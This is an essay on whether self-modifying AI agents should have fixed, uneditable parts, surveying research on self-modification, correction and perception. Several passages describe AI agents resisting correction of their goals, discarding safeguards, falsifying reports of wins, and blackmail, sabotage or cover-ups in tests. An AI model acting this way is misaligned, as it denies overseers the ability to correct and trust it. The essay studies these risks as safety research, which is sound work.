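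| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Value of playing on | Value of the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy (the result is the same) | 60 | 100 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 60 | About 10 | Keeps playing |

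The hedonistic agent counts its successor's satisfaction as success. The ignorant agent has the right goal but assumes it will play just as well after the change, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent recognizes both that its successor would play badly and that this matters. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

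For realistic agents, they proved that every later policy the agent adopts will score as well on u<sub>1</sub> as the original would have. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Their theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. The designers also don't need to punish self-modification, so the agent remains free to make useful changes such as speeding up its code.

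"Harmless" means harmless according to u<sub>1</sub>, and the theorem applies only to an agent whose initial policy is optimal by that standard. A safeguard that makes an agent refuse payments that u<sub>1</sub> favors would make the policy suboptimal, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent would keep it. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. The chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

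A realistic agent also creates problems. If the designers made a mistake in u<sub>1</sub> and try to fix it, the agent will resist. If they intended it to learn its values over time, it may modify itself to stop learning, because keeping its present values serves those values. It may also stop exploring its environment if exploration lowers its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge these problems but still suggest making agents realistic because the alternatives are worse.

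### Small errors of choice can grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best available option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied four ways an agent can fall slightly short of this. In the first three, a small number ε limits the size of the error. The table gives their upper bounds on the resulting loss, out of a possible total of 100, when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

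| Imperfection | What is wrong | Most the agent can lose | Does the limit grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | At the start, its plan is worth up to ε less than the best plan | 0.01 at first | Yes, up to 100 |
| Goals | Its utility at each step is off by up to ε | 2 | No |
| Beliefs | Its probabilities for what will happen next are off by up to ε | About 99.5 | No |
| Patience | It discounts the future too heavily | Depends on how much too heavily | No |

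Even if its error doesn't grow, an agent with slightly wrong beliefs can lose almost everything from the start, because a 1% error at each step adds up over the hundred or so steps that matter most to it. Tětek and colleagues show that the limit on this loss is at most twice the true worst case.

Because the agent otherwise chooses perfectly, errors in its goals, beliefs and patience do not compound. It judges every possible successor by the same slightly wrong standard and never picks one that does worse by that standard. The thousandth version may still have the first version's false belief, but self-modification has not made the error larger.

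Imperfect choice is different because discounting hides distant losses. Suppose the agent's plan will leave it at step t with a future worth δ less than it could have been. Seen from step 1, this loss counts for only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ. The plan is still within ε of the best as long as γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ ≤ ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>. The agent also cannot lose more than the maximum total, so its expected loss at step t is at most

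min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.027 at step 101, and about 1.5 at step 501. It reaches the ceiling of 100 near step 917. A less patient agent can deteriorate sooner. With γ = 0.9, the most it can lose is 10, and the limit reaches that ceiling near step 67.

Safeguards are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because their benefits often come much later. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a loss of 50 at step 901. Discounted to step 1, that benefit is worth only about 0.006. An agent could therefore discard the safeguard at the start and still be within 0.01 of the best choice.

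Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to the limit, showing that the limit is realistic as a worst case. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and one worth 0, and each version chooses a slightly different successor. With the numbers above, the agent takes the good action for 917 steps and the worthless one forever after, so testing its behavior at step 900 would reveal nothing wrong.

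A program that could never change might also work perfectly for 917 steps and then stop, if it contained a timer. Tětek and colleagues' comparison favors agents that cannot modify themselves if those agents stay within ε of the best at every step. A self-modifying agent has no guarantee of staying that close, because each new version needs to satisfy only the version that chose it. An unchanging standard that every new version had to meet would provide that guarantee.

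The formula is a bound and not a forecast. It gives the most that such an agent could lose, and how often real agents discard their safeguards is a question for experiments. The analysis also rests on ten assumptions that Tětek and colleagues spell out:

- The agent's errors never exceed a set size. The model does not consider how likely errors of different sizes are.
- The agent can make any change to itself at any time.
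- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification, which has no direct effect on the world.
- Human operators cannot correct its goals, knowledge or behavior.
- The aim is to find guarantees for the worst case, not the average.
- The utility available at each step is limited.
- The agent values the future less than the present.
- It discounts by the same factor at every step.
- It runs indefinitely.
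- It is separate from its environment and changes itself only through special actions.

Tětek and colleagues expect that relaxing some of these assumptions could give more optimistic results. The assumption that no human corrects the agent is probably the most important for safety, since an operator who noticed the agent getting worse could restore an earlier version. But in their worst case, there would be no bad behavior to notice until step 918. The discounting also matters. If the owners discounted the future as much as the agent does, they would have lost only 0.01 by their own reckoning. The loss is a problem when they care about the long run and gave the agent a discount factor only to make planning easier.

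### How useful edits can make an agent harder to correct

Correction works only if the agent can still learn from it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a "utility-learning tension" in which an edit can improve an agent's score on its current evidence while undermining its ability to learn reliably from new evidence.

The argument uses a standard guarantee from learning theory. Given enough examples, a learner will probably find a rule almost as good as the best one in the set it is choosing from, whatever process produced the examples. The number of examples it needs depends on the set's capacity. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that rules in the set can label in every possible way.

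For example, suppose the laboratory labels ten past payments as acceptable or unacceptable, and wants its agent to learn the rule behind the labels. If the agent considers only rules of the form "allow payments below some amount", the VC dimension is 1. Such a rule would rarely fit random labels on ten payments, so if one fits all ten, it has probably captured something real. But if the agent can use any polynomial curve of degree 9 to separate acceptable amounts from unacceptable ones, the VC dimension is 10. Whatever the labels on ten different amounts, some curve will fit them, even if the laboratory chose the labels by tossing a coin. Fitting all ten is then no evidence that the agent will judge the eleventh payment correctly.

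Wang and colleagues use polynomials to show how an agent could reach this state gradually. The agent raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves its score, and each step looks sensible. If the degree has no limit, the agent's capacity can keep growing until no amount of data is enough for the guarantee. They compare this to a coding agent that keeps adding memories, templates and planning tools to pass a visible set of tests. The range of programs it can produce may grow faster than the tests can show which ones are good.

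They proved that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite bound K on the capacity of everything the agent can reach:

VC(G<sub>reach</sub>) ≤ K.

Here G<sub>reach</sub> is the set of all rules available to any version that the agent's way of choosing edits could lead to. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because every version might contain only one rule, and so have a VC dimension of 0, while the agent could still reach any rule by rewriting itself.

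This theorem does not show that rational agents will exceed the bound, which Wang and colleagues prove only for a special case where an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit is always available and the agent's utility function directly rewards extra capacity. Their agent also accepts an edit when it can prove an immediate gain in utility. A realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would consider the long-term effects, and might decline an edit that made it a worse learner. High capacity also does not always prevent learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than these worst-case guarantees suggest, but argue that this gives no general assurance about an agent that can keep adding capacity.

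### Losing the ability to take correction

A far-sighted agent would have reason to protect its ability to learn about the world, but not necessarily its ability to learn that its goals are wrong. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper by Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), addresses this problem. It defines an agent as "teachable" if it can still absorb corrections and new constraints after any sequence of self-edits that its controls permit.

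Suppose an agent has no hostility toward its owners and learns from both task rewards and human corrections, which sometimes reduce its reward. An edit that gives corrections slightly less weight will raise its score. After many such edits, the agent may still perform well and run its usual learning procedure, but corrections will have almost no effect. It could also discard concepts that its tasks do not require, such as consent, and then be unable to understand corrections about them. Or it could start rejecting any edit that would make it easier to correct.

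Excess capacity makes the problem worse because human corrections are scarce, and an agent with enough capacity can treat each one as a special case. If its owners tell it not to pay an unverified supplier, it might learn never to pay that supplier but keep paying other unverified ones.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on artificial data. They trained the same type of model either up to a set limit or well beyond it, then gave both versions the same corrective training. Accuracy on the original task was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the correction improved the overtrained model by 0.44 percentage points and the other by 0.50. This is weak evidence, because the reported variation in each improvement was more than 0.3 points, several times the difference between them, and neither model edited itself. The experiment shows at most that further training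 can slightly reduce the effect of correction without noticeably reducing performance.

### The gate that has to stay fixed

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes a rule called Two-Gate to keep self-improvement within the capacity bound. One gate requires a new version to perform clearly better on validation data, which are examples set aside from training. The other requires all its possible rules to belong to a set G<sub>K</sub> whose capacity is at most K. The performance gate is

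error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε<sub>V</sub> + τ),

where ε<sub>V</sub> is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The formula counts ε<sub>V</sub> twice because both measurements could be wrong. If ε<sub>V</sub> is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, a new version must appear at least 8 points better. It will then very probably be at least 2 points better in reality. An agent that starts with a 30% error rate, in a setting where the lowest possible is 10%, could therefore make at most ten such improvements.

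The designers must choose G<sub>K</sub> before anyone looks at the validation data. Otherwise the agent could choose a set of rules that happened to do well on those examples, and ε<sub>V</sub> would no longer limit the error. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a source that doesn't change, which is seldom true for a deployed agent. Capacity is also difficult to measure, especially when an agent changes its memory, tools and code together. Wang and colleagues consider how to measure it reliably an open problem.

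The bound and the gate that enforces it are both fixed constraints. An agent that benefits from extra capacity also benefits from weakening the gate. Wang and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the gate staying the same, or on every change to it preserving the same bound. Something must then check those changes, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. In their 2026 paper, they propose ways to put the gate beyond the agent's control, such as outside approval, hardware restrictions and monitors that the agent cannot alter. They also suggest keeping the agent changeable by setting aside part of its learning capacity for human correction and permanently preventing it from using that part for anything else.

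A perfectly rational agent might voluntarily adopt such a bound if its goals gave it reason to remain a good learner. But it would have to keep valuing the bound through every later version of itself, and the results of Tětek and colleagues give no assurance that an imperfect agent would.

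## The case that fixed parts freeze mistakes and limit improvement

Locking part of an agent prevents that part from getting better as well as worse. Critics can argue that fixed parts limit what a self-improving agent can achieve and preserve their designers' mistakes. They can also argue that an agent that understands the reasons for good behavior will handle unexpected situations better than one that only follows rules.

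### Hyperagents and the ceiling on progress

Zhang and colleagues divide a self-improving system into two programs. The task agent does the scored work, such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent edits agents to produce new versions. A fixed meta agent limits improvement to what its designers thought of. Adding a third program to improve the meta agent would not solve the problem, because the third program would then be the fixed one.

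To solve this, they put the task agent and the meta agent into one program and let the meta agent edit all of it, including itself. They call the result a hyperagent. Each run starts with one very simple hyperagent. In every round, the system picks earlier versions from an archive, each of these writes a modified copy of itself, and the evaluator scores the copies. Any copy that runs joins the archive, even if it scores badly, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one.

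The researchers ran each experiment five times. In paper review, the agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced on making the robot walk forward, but the final test was to make it raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests, which the agents could not see while they were improving.

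| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, but the starting meta agent makes every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, but with no archive of earlier versions | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

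The third row supports the ceiling argument. When the starting meta agent had to make every edit, the median score for paper review stayed at zero and the robot score rose much less.

But the zeros exaggerate the effect. The starting agent scored zero at paper review because it did not format its answers as required, and part of the later improvement came from learning to do so. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time. A reviewer that ignores the papers can therefore score about 0.5, which makes 0.5 a fairer baseline than zero for judging the 0.710 score.

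The customized Darwin Gödel Machine also weakens the argument. It could not change its method of choosing improvements, but the researchers had rewritten that method for the new tasks, and it did almost as well as the hyperagents, with no statistically significant difference. On a coding benchmark, which suited the original method, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 0.142 to 0.307. A fixed method held agents back badly only when it did not fit the task, and otherwise limited them little or not at all.

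Editable meta agents had a clearer advantage on a task that nobody had prepared them for. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robots, and set them to produce agents that could grade solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. Their measure was improvement@50:

improvement@50 = (test score of the best task agent after 50 rounds) − (test score of the first task agent).

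This measure was 0 for both the simple starting meta agent and agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine, but 0.630 for the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from a better way of making improvements. Without being told to, the hyperagents had built tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for notes about what had worked. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer so far but rejected too many good papers.

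However, the researchers froze the meta agents during this test, so the transferred ones produced their gains while locked. In a separate experiment, hyperagents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. The transferred ones reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Designers might therefore be able to let a part evolve during development and then lock it, losing little performance on tasks like this one.

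### What hyperagents cannot edit

Zhang and colleagues list what lies on each side of their edit boundary:

- **Editable:** prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling, the code that interprets the base model's answers, the order of steps, and the number and arrangement of calls to the model.
- **Fixed:** the evaluator, the task data, the base model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which earlier versions to build on.

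They kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to make different runs comparable. They also write that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware, the environment it runs in, or its objective. In their view, hyperagents move this boundary much further out but do not remove it.

The rule for choosing earlier versions has a large influence on how the agents develop. It gives each version the weight

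1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − m)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the version's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working copies it has already produced. A version that scores exactly m and has produced three copies gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A version that scores 0.1 less and has produced none gets about 0.27, so the system is about twice as likely to build on the weaker version.

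In a side experiment, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon developed variants of a well-known method that favors options with good results or few trials. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the handcrafted rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the results give no evidence that the handcrafted rule held the agents back.

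Other fixed parts may have limited improvement, which leveled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unchanging tasks and evaluator could be the reason. They would eventually like agents to be able to change more of the system, including the evaluation and the hardware. But the evaluator's scores are the evidence that other edits are improvements, and they would no longer be reliable evidence if the agent could rewrite the evaluator. The possibility that fixed parts limit improvement is therefore a good reason to make more of an agent editable, but a much weaker reason to leave nothing fixed.

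### A mistake that no evidence can correct

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a permanent mistake, but it does little harm because people can rely on a ruler instead. A mistaken safeguard can do more harm if its decisions are final, because the agent cannot overrule it.

A fixed check that limits a laboratory's ordering agent to $1,000 a day can become too strict. If a supplier raises the price of an essential enzyme to $1,100, the agent can't buy it. The agent may know why the purchase was blocked and be right that the limit should change, but the check has no input for that knowledge. The limit can also become too loose. If the laboratory loses half its funding, the check will keep approving $1,000 a day until the money runs out.

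Such mistakes become more likely with time. Suppose the limit was right when it was written, but each month there is a 2% chance that prices, budgets or laws change enough to make it wrong. The chance that it is still right after three years is 0.98<sup>36</sup>, or about 48%.

A mistake in a fixed evaluator can also spread to the editable parts of the agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark contains undesirable biases, a hyperagent will optimize for them and may make their effects worse. In paper review, the score measures agreement with past conference decisions. If human reviewers had unfairly rejected papers on some topic, an agent that learned to do the same would score higher, and the system would be more likely to build on it. The agent's prompts, memory and tools would gradually adapt to the reviewers' mistake.

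### Closed to the agent, open to its developers

These examples assume that nobody can change the faulty part. But a part that the agent cannot edit may still be open to other people:

| Who can change the part | Example | What happens to a mistake in it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A program permanently built into a chip | It lasts as long as the chip is in use |
| Only the developers | A spending check on a server that the agent cannot alter | The developers can correct it if they notice |
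| Only the agent | Notes encrypted with a key that only the agent has | The agent can correct it if it considers it a mistake |
| Both | A prompt file that both can edit | Either can correct it, and either can undo the correction |

The objection that fixed parts freeze mistakes is strongest against the first row. A mistake in a second-row module lasts only until the developers find and correct it. If the laboratory's owners reviewed the limit every three months and always caught problems, a wrong limit would last three months at most. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists in human vision, which has no developers to correct it, so it is weak evidence of how long a mistake in software has to last.

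Closing a part to the agent can also make human correction more reliable. Suppose the owners lower the limit to $500 after the laboratory loses half its funding. An agent that can edit the check may notice that more orders are failing and raise the limit again. The owners' correction stays in place if only they can edit the check.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the agent's values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It explains that training is still far from perfect, so any version of Claude might have harmful values or mistaken views. People need to be able to find and correct such problems. If a correction required the agent's approval, an agent like Everitt and colleagues' realistic one would refuse it.

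The agent's knowledge can still be useful. The agent may be the first to learn that the price of the enzyme has gone up, and it can report this and ask for a higher limit without being allowed to change the limit itself. This takes some time, and the owners have to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, but it keeps a mistake in the agent's reasoning from directly becoming a mistake in the check.

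### When the developers are wrong

Developers who can correct a mistake may still not do so. They may not notice it, particularly when a check wrongly approves an order, which is less likely to draw a complaint than wrongly blocking one. They may also disagree about the right rule, or benefit from the wrong one.

Even careful developers write rules that conflict. Anthropic gave the same scenarios to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that the models responded very differently to many of them. The researchers also found contradictions and ambiguities in the written specification of model behavior they were assessing. Locking such a document would preserve its contradictions. If the laboratory had one rule never to spend more than $1,000 and another never to delay safety equipment, its agent would have to break one of them when the laboratory needed a $1,200 fire cabinet.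 Askell and colleagues expect their own document to be unclear or contradictory in places, say that parts of it may look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and plan to keep revising it.

It may also become harder to distinguish agents from developers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 doing work that human developers usually do. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a way to reduce one kind of misbehavior, such as deception, and trained another model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. Across ten kinds of misbehavior, the best methods significantly reduced the problem and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours.

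These agents changed other models, not themselves, and public benchmarks measured the results. But suppose a company lets one copy of a model retrain the next version of that model. The working agent cannot edit a safeguard in its own weights, but its developers can, and one of those developers is a copy of the agent. If both copies have the same mistaken values, the copy acting as developer may approve what the agent would have done. The distinction between agent and developers offers protection only if whoever can edit a part can recognize mistakes that the agent cannot.

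### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Some critics would trace the problem back to the decision to control an agent by rules. A rule can be right in every case its author considered and still be wrong in a new one. An agent that understands the rule's purpose might do better.

Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and are harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that the rules' writers did not foresee, and following the rules rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Askell and colleagues therefore generally favor good values and judgment in the constitution, and try to explain the rules they do include.

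One of their reasons is that they think training a model to behave in even a narrow way can broadly affect its understanding of what it is. Suppose developers taught Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this would not help. Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then act on that in unrelated situations.

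The constitution still includes some hard constraints, actions that Claude should never take. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that doing so would be right. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make the most sense when mistakes would be severe, judgment may be unreliable, or flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

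### The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone. The researchers used three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did these things in 22% of trials on average. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples, measuring each set's size in tokens (fragments of words).

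| Examples used in training | Size | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

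The AI behaved well in all the examples in the second and third rows, but the examples that included its reasoning worked much better. The results were similar when every set had the same number of examples, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference.

The advice examples are more striking because they differ more from the test. In each, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks an AI what to do. The AI is not in danger and takes no action itself. Claude drafted answers, then revised them with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the revision, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of trials. Most of the improvement evidently came from the quality of the advice, not from exposure to ethical dilemmas alone.

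Training on cases like the test also failed to reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, even though it lowered misbehavior on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehavior on a test that resembles the training data can therefore hide a problem.

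In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted the test dilemmas. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. Anthropic describes a simpler demonstration that explanations affect what a model learns. Researchers taught one model that its taste in cheese reflected a concern for affordability, and another that it reflected pro-American values. They then trained both on the same cheese preferences, and each model developed preferences on other matters that fit the explanation it had received.

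None of these experiments compared explained rules with unexplained ones. Kutasov and colleagues compared good behavior with and without the reasoning behind it, which tests something close to the critics' claim but not identical to it. They caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations, that they worked mainly with smaller models, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

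### Evidence that the lessons do not always carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that teaching through documents does not work everywhere.

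Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, is also cautious. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update describes a team's research priorities and gives no failure rate to compare with the 1% in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it came seven months later and draws on experience with more capable models. Together, the two suggest that explanations can help a model generalize, sometimes a great deal, but that developers cannot yet count on it.

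### A trained rule is a disposition

Even the firmest rule in the constitution exists in Claude only as a tendency that training has left in its weights, not as a fixed module. A spending check is a fixed module, a separate program that runs on every payment and gives the same answer to the same figures. A model trained to refuse large payments has no such program, so whether it refuses depends on how it interprets the situation.

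Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in the research sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model was partly playing a different character, to which its safety training applied less strongly. A self-editing agent that can rewrite its own prompt might make such a change by accident, for example by copying instructions written for an assistant with another name. Its training might then restrain it less even though its weights were unchanged.

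The experiments on reasons therefore compare ways of creating dispositions, and do not show that either kind is safer than a lock. The spending check does not need to generalize, because it applies the same test to every payment. But it will approve a $900 order from a fraudulent supplier, while an agent that understood why the laboratory limits its spending might refuse. Designers need the agent to have good dispositions for the many decisions that no check covers. If those dispositions generalize unreliably, designers have more reason to lock the few parts where a single mistake would be severe.

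## Is human perception closed to reasoning?

The idea of protecting an AI agent with fixed parts is appealing partly because some human perceptions persist even when people know they are wrong. Someone who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure still sees them as unequal, and Fodor used this more than any other evidence to argue that vision is encapsulated. Critics have replied that training can change vision, that the illusion depends on where a person grew up, and that beliefs and wishes affect what people see. Some of these objections have held up much better than others.

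### Churchland's objections and Fodor's replies

Churchland's *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988) argued that encapsulation would not make observation neutral. It also argued, from three main kinds of evidence, that vision is almost certainly not encapsulated.

One was that people can change how some pictures look by thinking about them differently. Besides familiar examples such as the duck-rabbit drawing, he described a trick with a folded card. The viewer stands the card upright so that one inside face is in slight shadow. Both faces look the same color, because the visual system attributes the difference in brightness to the shadow. If the viewer then closes one eye and imagines that the fold points toward them, the card seems to turn inside out. The shadowed face then looks like a different color, because a shadow would no longer explain the difference in brightness.

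Fodor gave the same answer as for other ambiguous figures. He said that viewers change only what their eyes take in, and the rest, including the color change, follows automatically. They cannot decide which figures are ambiguous, what the two appearances will be, or what else will change when the figure flips.

Churchland also described experiments with lenses that turn the visual world upside down. People who put them on know what the lenses do, but the world still looks upside down to them. After a week or so of walking around and handling things, it stops seeming upside down. When they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again.

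Fodor accepted that adapting to the lenses was a real change in perception, but thought it was a special case. Growing animals have to keep adjusting the link between what they see and how they move because their bodies change size, so the lenses would be an extreme test of a mechanism that everyone already uses. He cited evidence that subjects adapt little when they are wheeled around and cannot act on what they see. He challenged Churchland to find a change in perception that growth gave no reason to expect, such as someone's vision changing because they had learned physics.

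Churchland's last argument concerned the Müller-Lyer illusion itself. According to the usual textbook explanation, people see the illusion because they have learned to correct for distance when judging size. If so, someone raised for long enough in very different surroundings should not see it. Churchland granted that nobody can make the illusion disappear by a brief effort of will, but he thought the important question was whether perception could change at all, including through long training.

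Fodor replied that nobody knew how much long training could change vision. His argument only required vision to be "encapsulated enough" for scientists with different theories to agree on what they observe. Both men therefore accepted that knowledge does not immediately remove the illusion, and neither had evidence of how years of different experience would affect it.

### Resisting a belief now and changing over years

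In *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, McCauley and Henrich (2006) thought that such evidence had existed since the 1960s. They distinguished two ways learning could affect an illusion. In synchronic penetration, a new belief or experience changes how the figure looks within seconds. In diachronic penetration, the change takes weeks or longer.

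Their data came from a project by Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits. Fieldworkers in many societies showed people versions of the figure with lines of different lengths and asked which line was longer. The strength of the illusion is

PSE = 100 × (a − b) / b,

where b is the length of the line with spreading fins, and a is the length that the line with arrowheads must have before people are equally likely to call either one longer. PSE stands for "point of subjective equality". A PSE of zero means that there is no illusion.

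| Group | People tested | PSE |
|---|---|---|
| Children in Evanston, Illinois | 77 | Over 20% |
| Adults in Evanston, Illinois | 111 | 19% |
| Bété children, Ivory Coast | 37 | 3% |
| San adults, Kalahari Desert | 36 | 1% |
| Suku children, Congo | 21 | 0% |

If the line with spreading fins was 10 centimeters long, the average adult in Evanston judged the other line equal to it when that line was 11.9 centimeters long, and the average San adult when it was 10.1. Most of the 17 groups fell between these extremes. A group of South African mine workers also showed almost no illusion.

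The differences appeared early in life, with children's scores closely tracking adults' across societies (a correlation of 0.81). Separate studies of Americans found that the illusion weakens between ages 5 and 12, strengthens somewhat until about 20, and then stays the same until old age. McCauley and Henrich concluded that whatever causes the differences between societies acts during the first twenty years of life, mostly before age 11. A popular proposed cause was growing up among buildings and furniture with square corners, which might teach the visual system to treat certain angles as signs of depth. Another was exposure to pictures drawn in perspective.

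These findings create a dilemma for Fodor. If encapsulation means that experience cannot reshape vision, the findings are evidence against it. If encapsulation allows such reshaping, people with different upbringings might see things differently, and it would no longer guarantee shared observations. His best reply was that vision only needs to be encapsulated enough for observers to agree. That seems reasonable for most of science, since two people can differ over the Müller-Lyer figure and still agree that a needle points to 7.

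But McCauley and Henrich stopped short of claiming that vision is open in general. They said the data do not show that a belief can weaken the illusion in the moment, or even that adults' vision can change over years. They compared vision to language. A child can learn the sounds of any language, but adult native Japanese speakers often have trouble distinguishing the English "r" and "l". A visual system that worked this way would be open during childhood and largely closed afterward.

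### Evidence that culture does not create the illusion

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reexamined the subject and concluded that the illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists most often study.) Chaz Firestone is also a leading defender of the view that thought does not affect perception.

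Some of their evidence comes from animals. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The fish tended to choose the line that looks longer to people. They had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, so they had little chance to learn about the corners of rooms. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also behave as though they see the illusion.

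Alex, a grey parrot, had learned to name the color of the bigger or smaller of two objects, or to say "none" if they were the same size. In *Processing of the Müller-Lyer illusion by a grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg, Vicinay and Cavanagh (2008) showed him figures with differently colored lines and asked which color was bigger or smaller. In 50 tests where people would see the illusion, he reported it 32 times and the reverse twice. The illusion disappeared when the fins were nearly perpendicular to the lines or when the lines were much thicker than the fins, as it tends to for people. Alex lived among people and their furniture, so his results are weaker evidence about the role of upbringing than the guppies' results, but they suggest that quite different brains process the figure in similar ways.

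The most direct test of whether people have to learn the illusion comes from children who have just gained sight. Amir and Firestone describe a 2015 study by Gandhi and colleagues of nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had dense cataracts in both eyes, apparently since birth. Surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye, and the children wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, the researchers showed them several versions of the figure, and every child saw the illusion in every version. If each child had guessed once, the chance of all nine giving the expected answer would have been 1 in 2<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.2%.

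Joseph Henrich and colleagues later objected that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and the researchers did not establish how much the children had seen earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children are enough when all of them give the same result. They accept that some of the children may have been able to detect light or nearby movement, but doubt that this could have taught them about corners or perspective. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* provides a little more support. Two children tested four to six days after surgery on both eyes were more susceptible to illusions of length, including the Müller-Lyer, than to illusions of size.

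An older case suggests the opposite. The psychologist Richard Gregory studied a man who lost his sight in early infancy, regained it about fifty years later, and was largely free of such illusions. But one man who had been blind for decades is weaker evidence than nine children tested under similar conditions.

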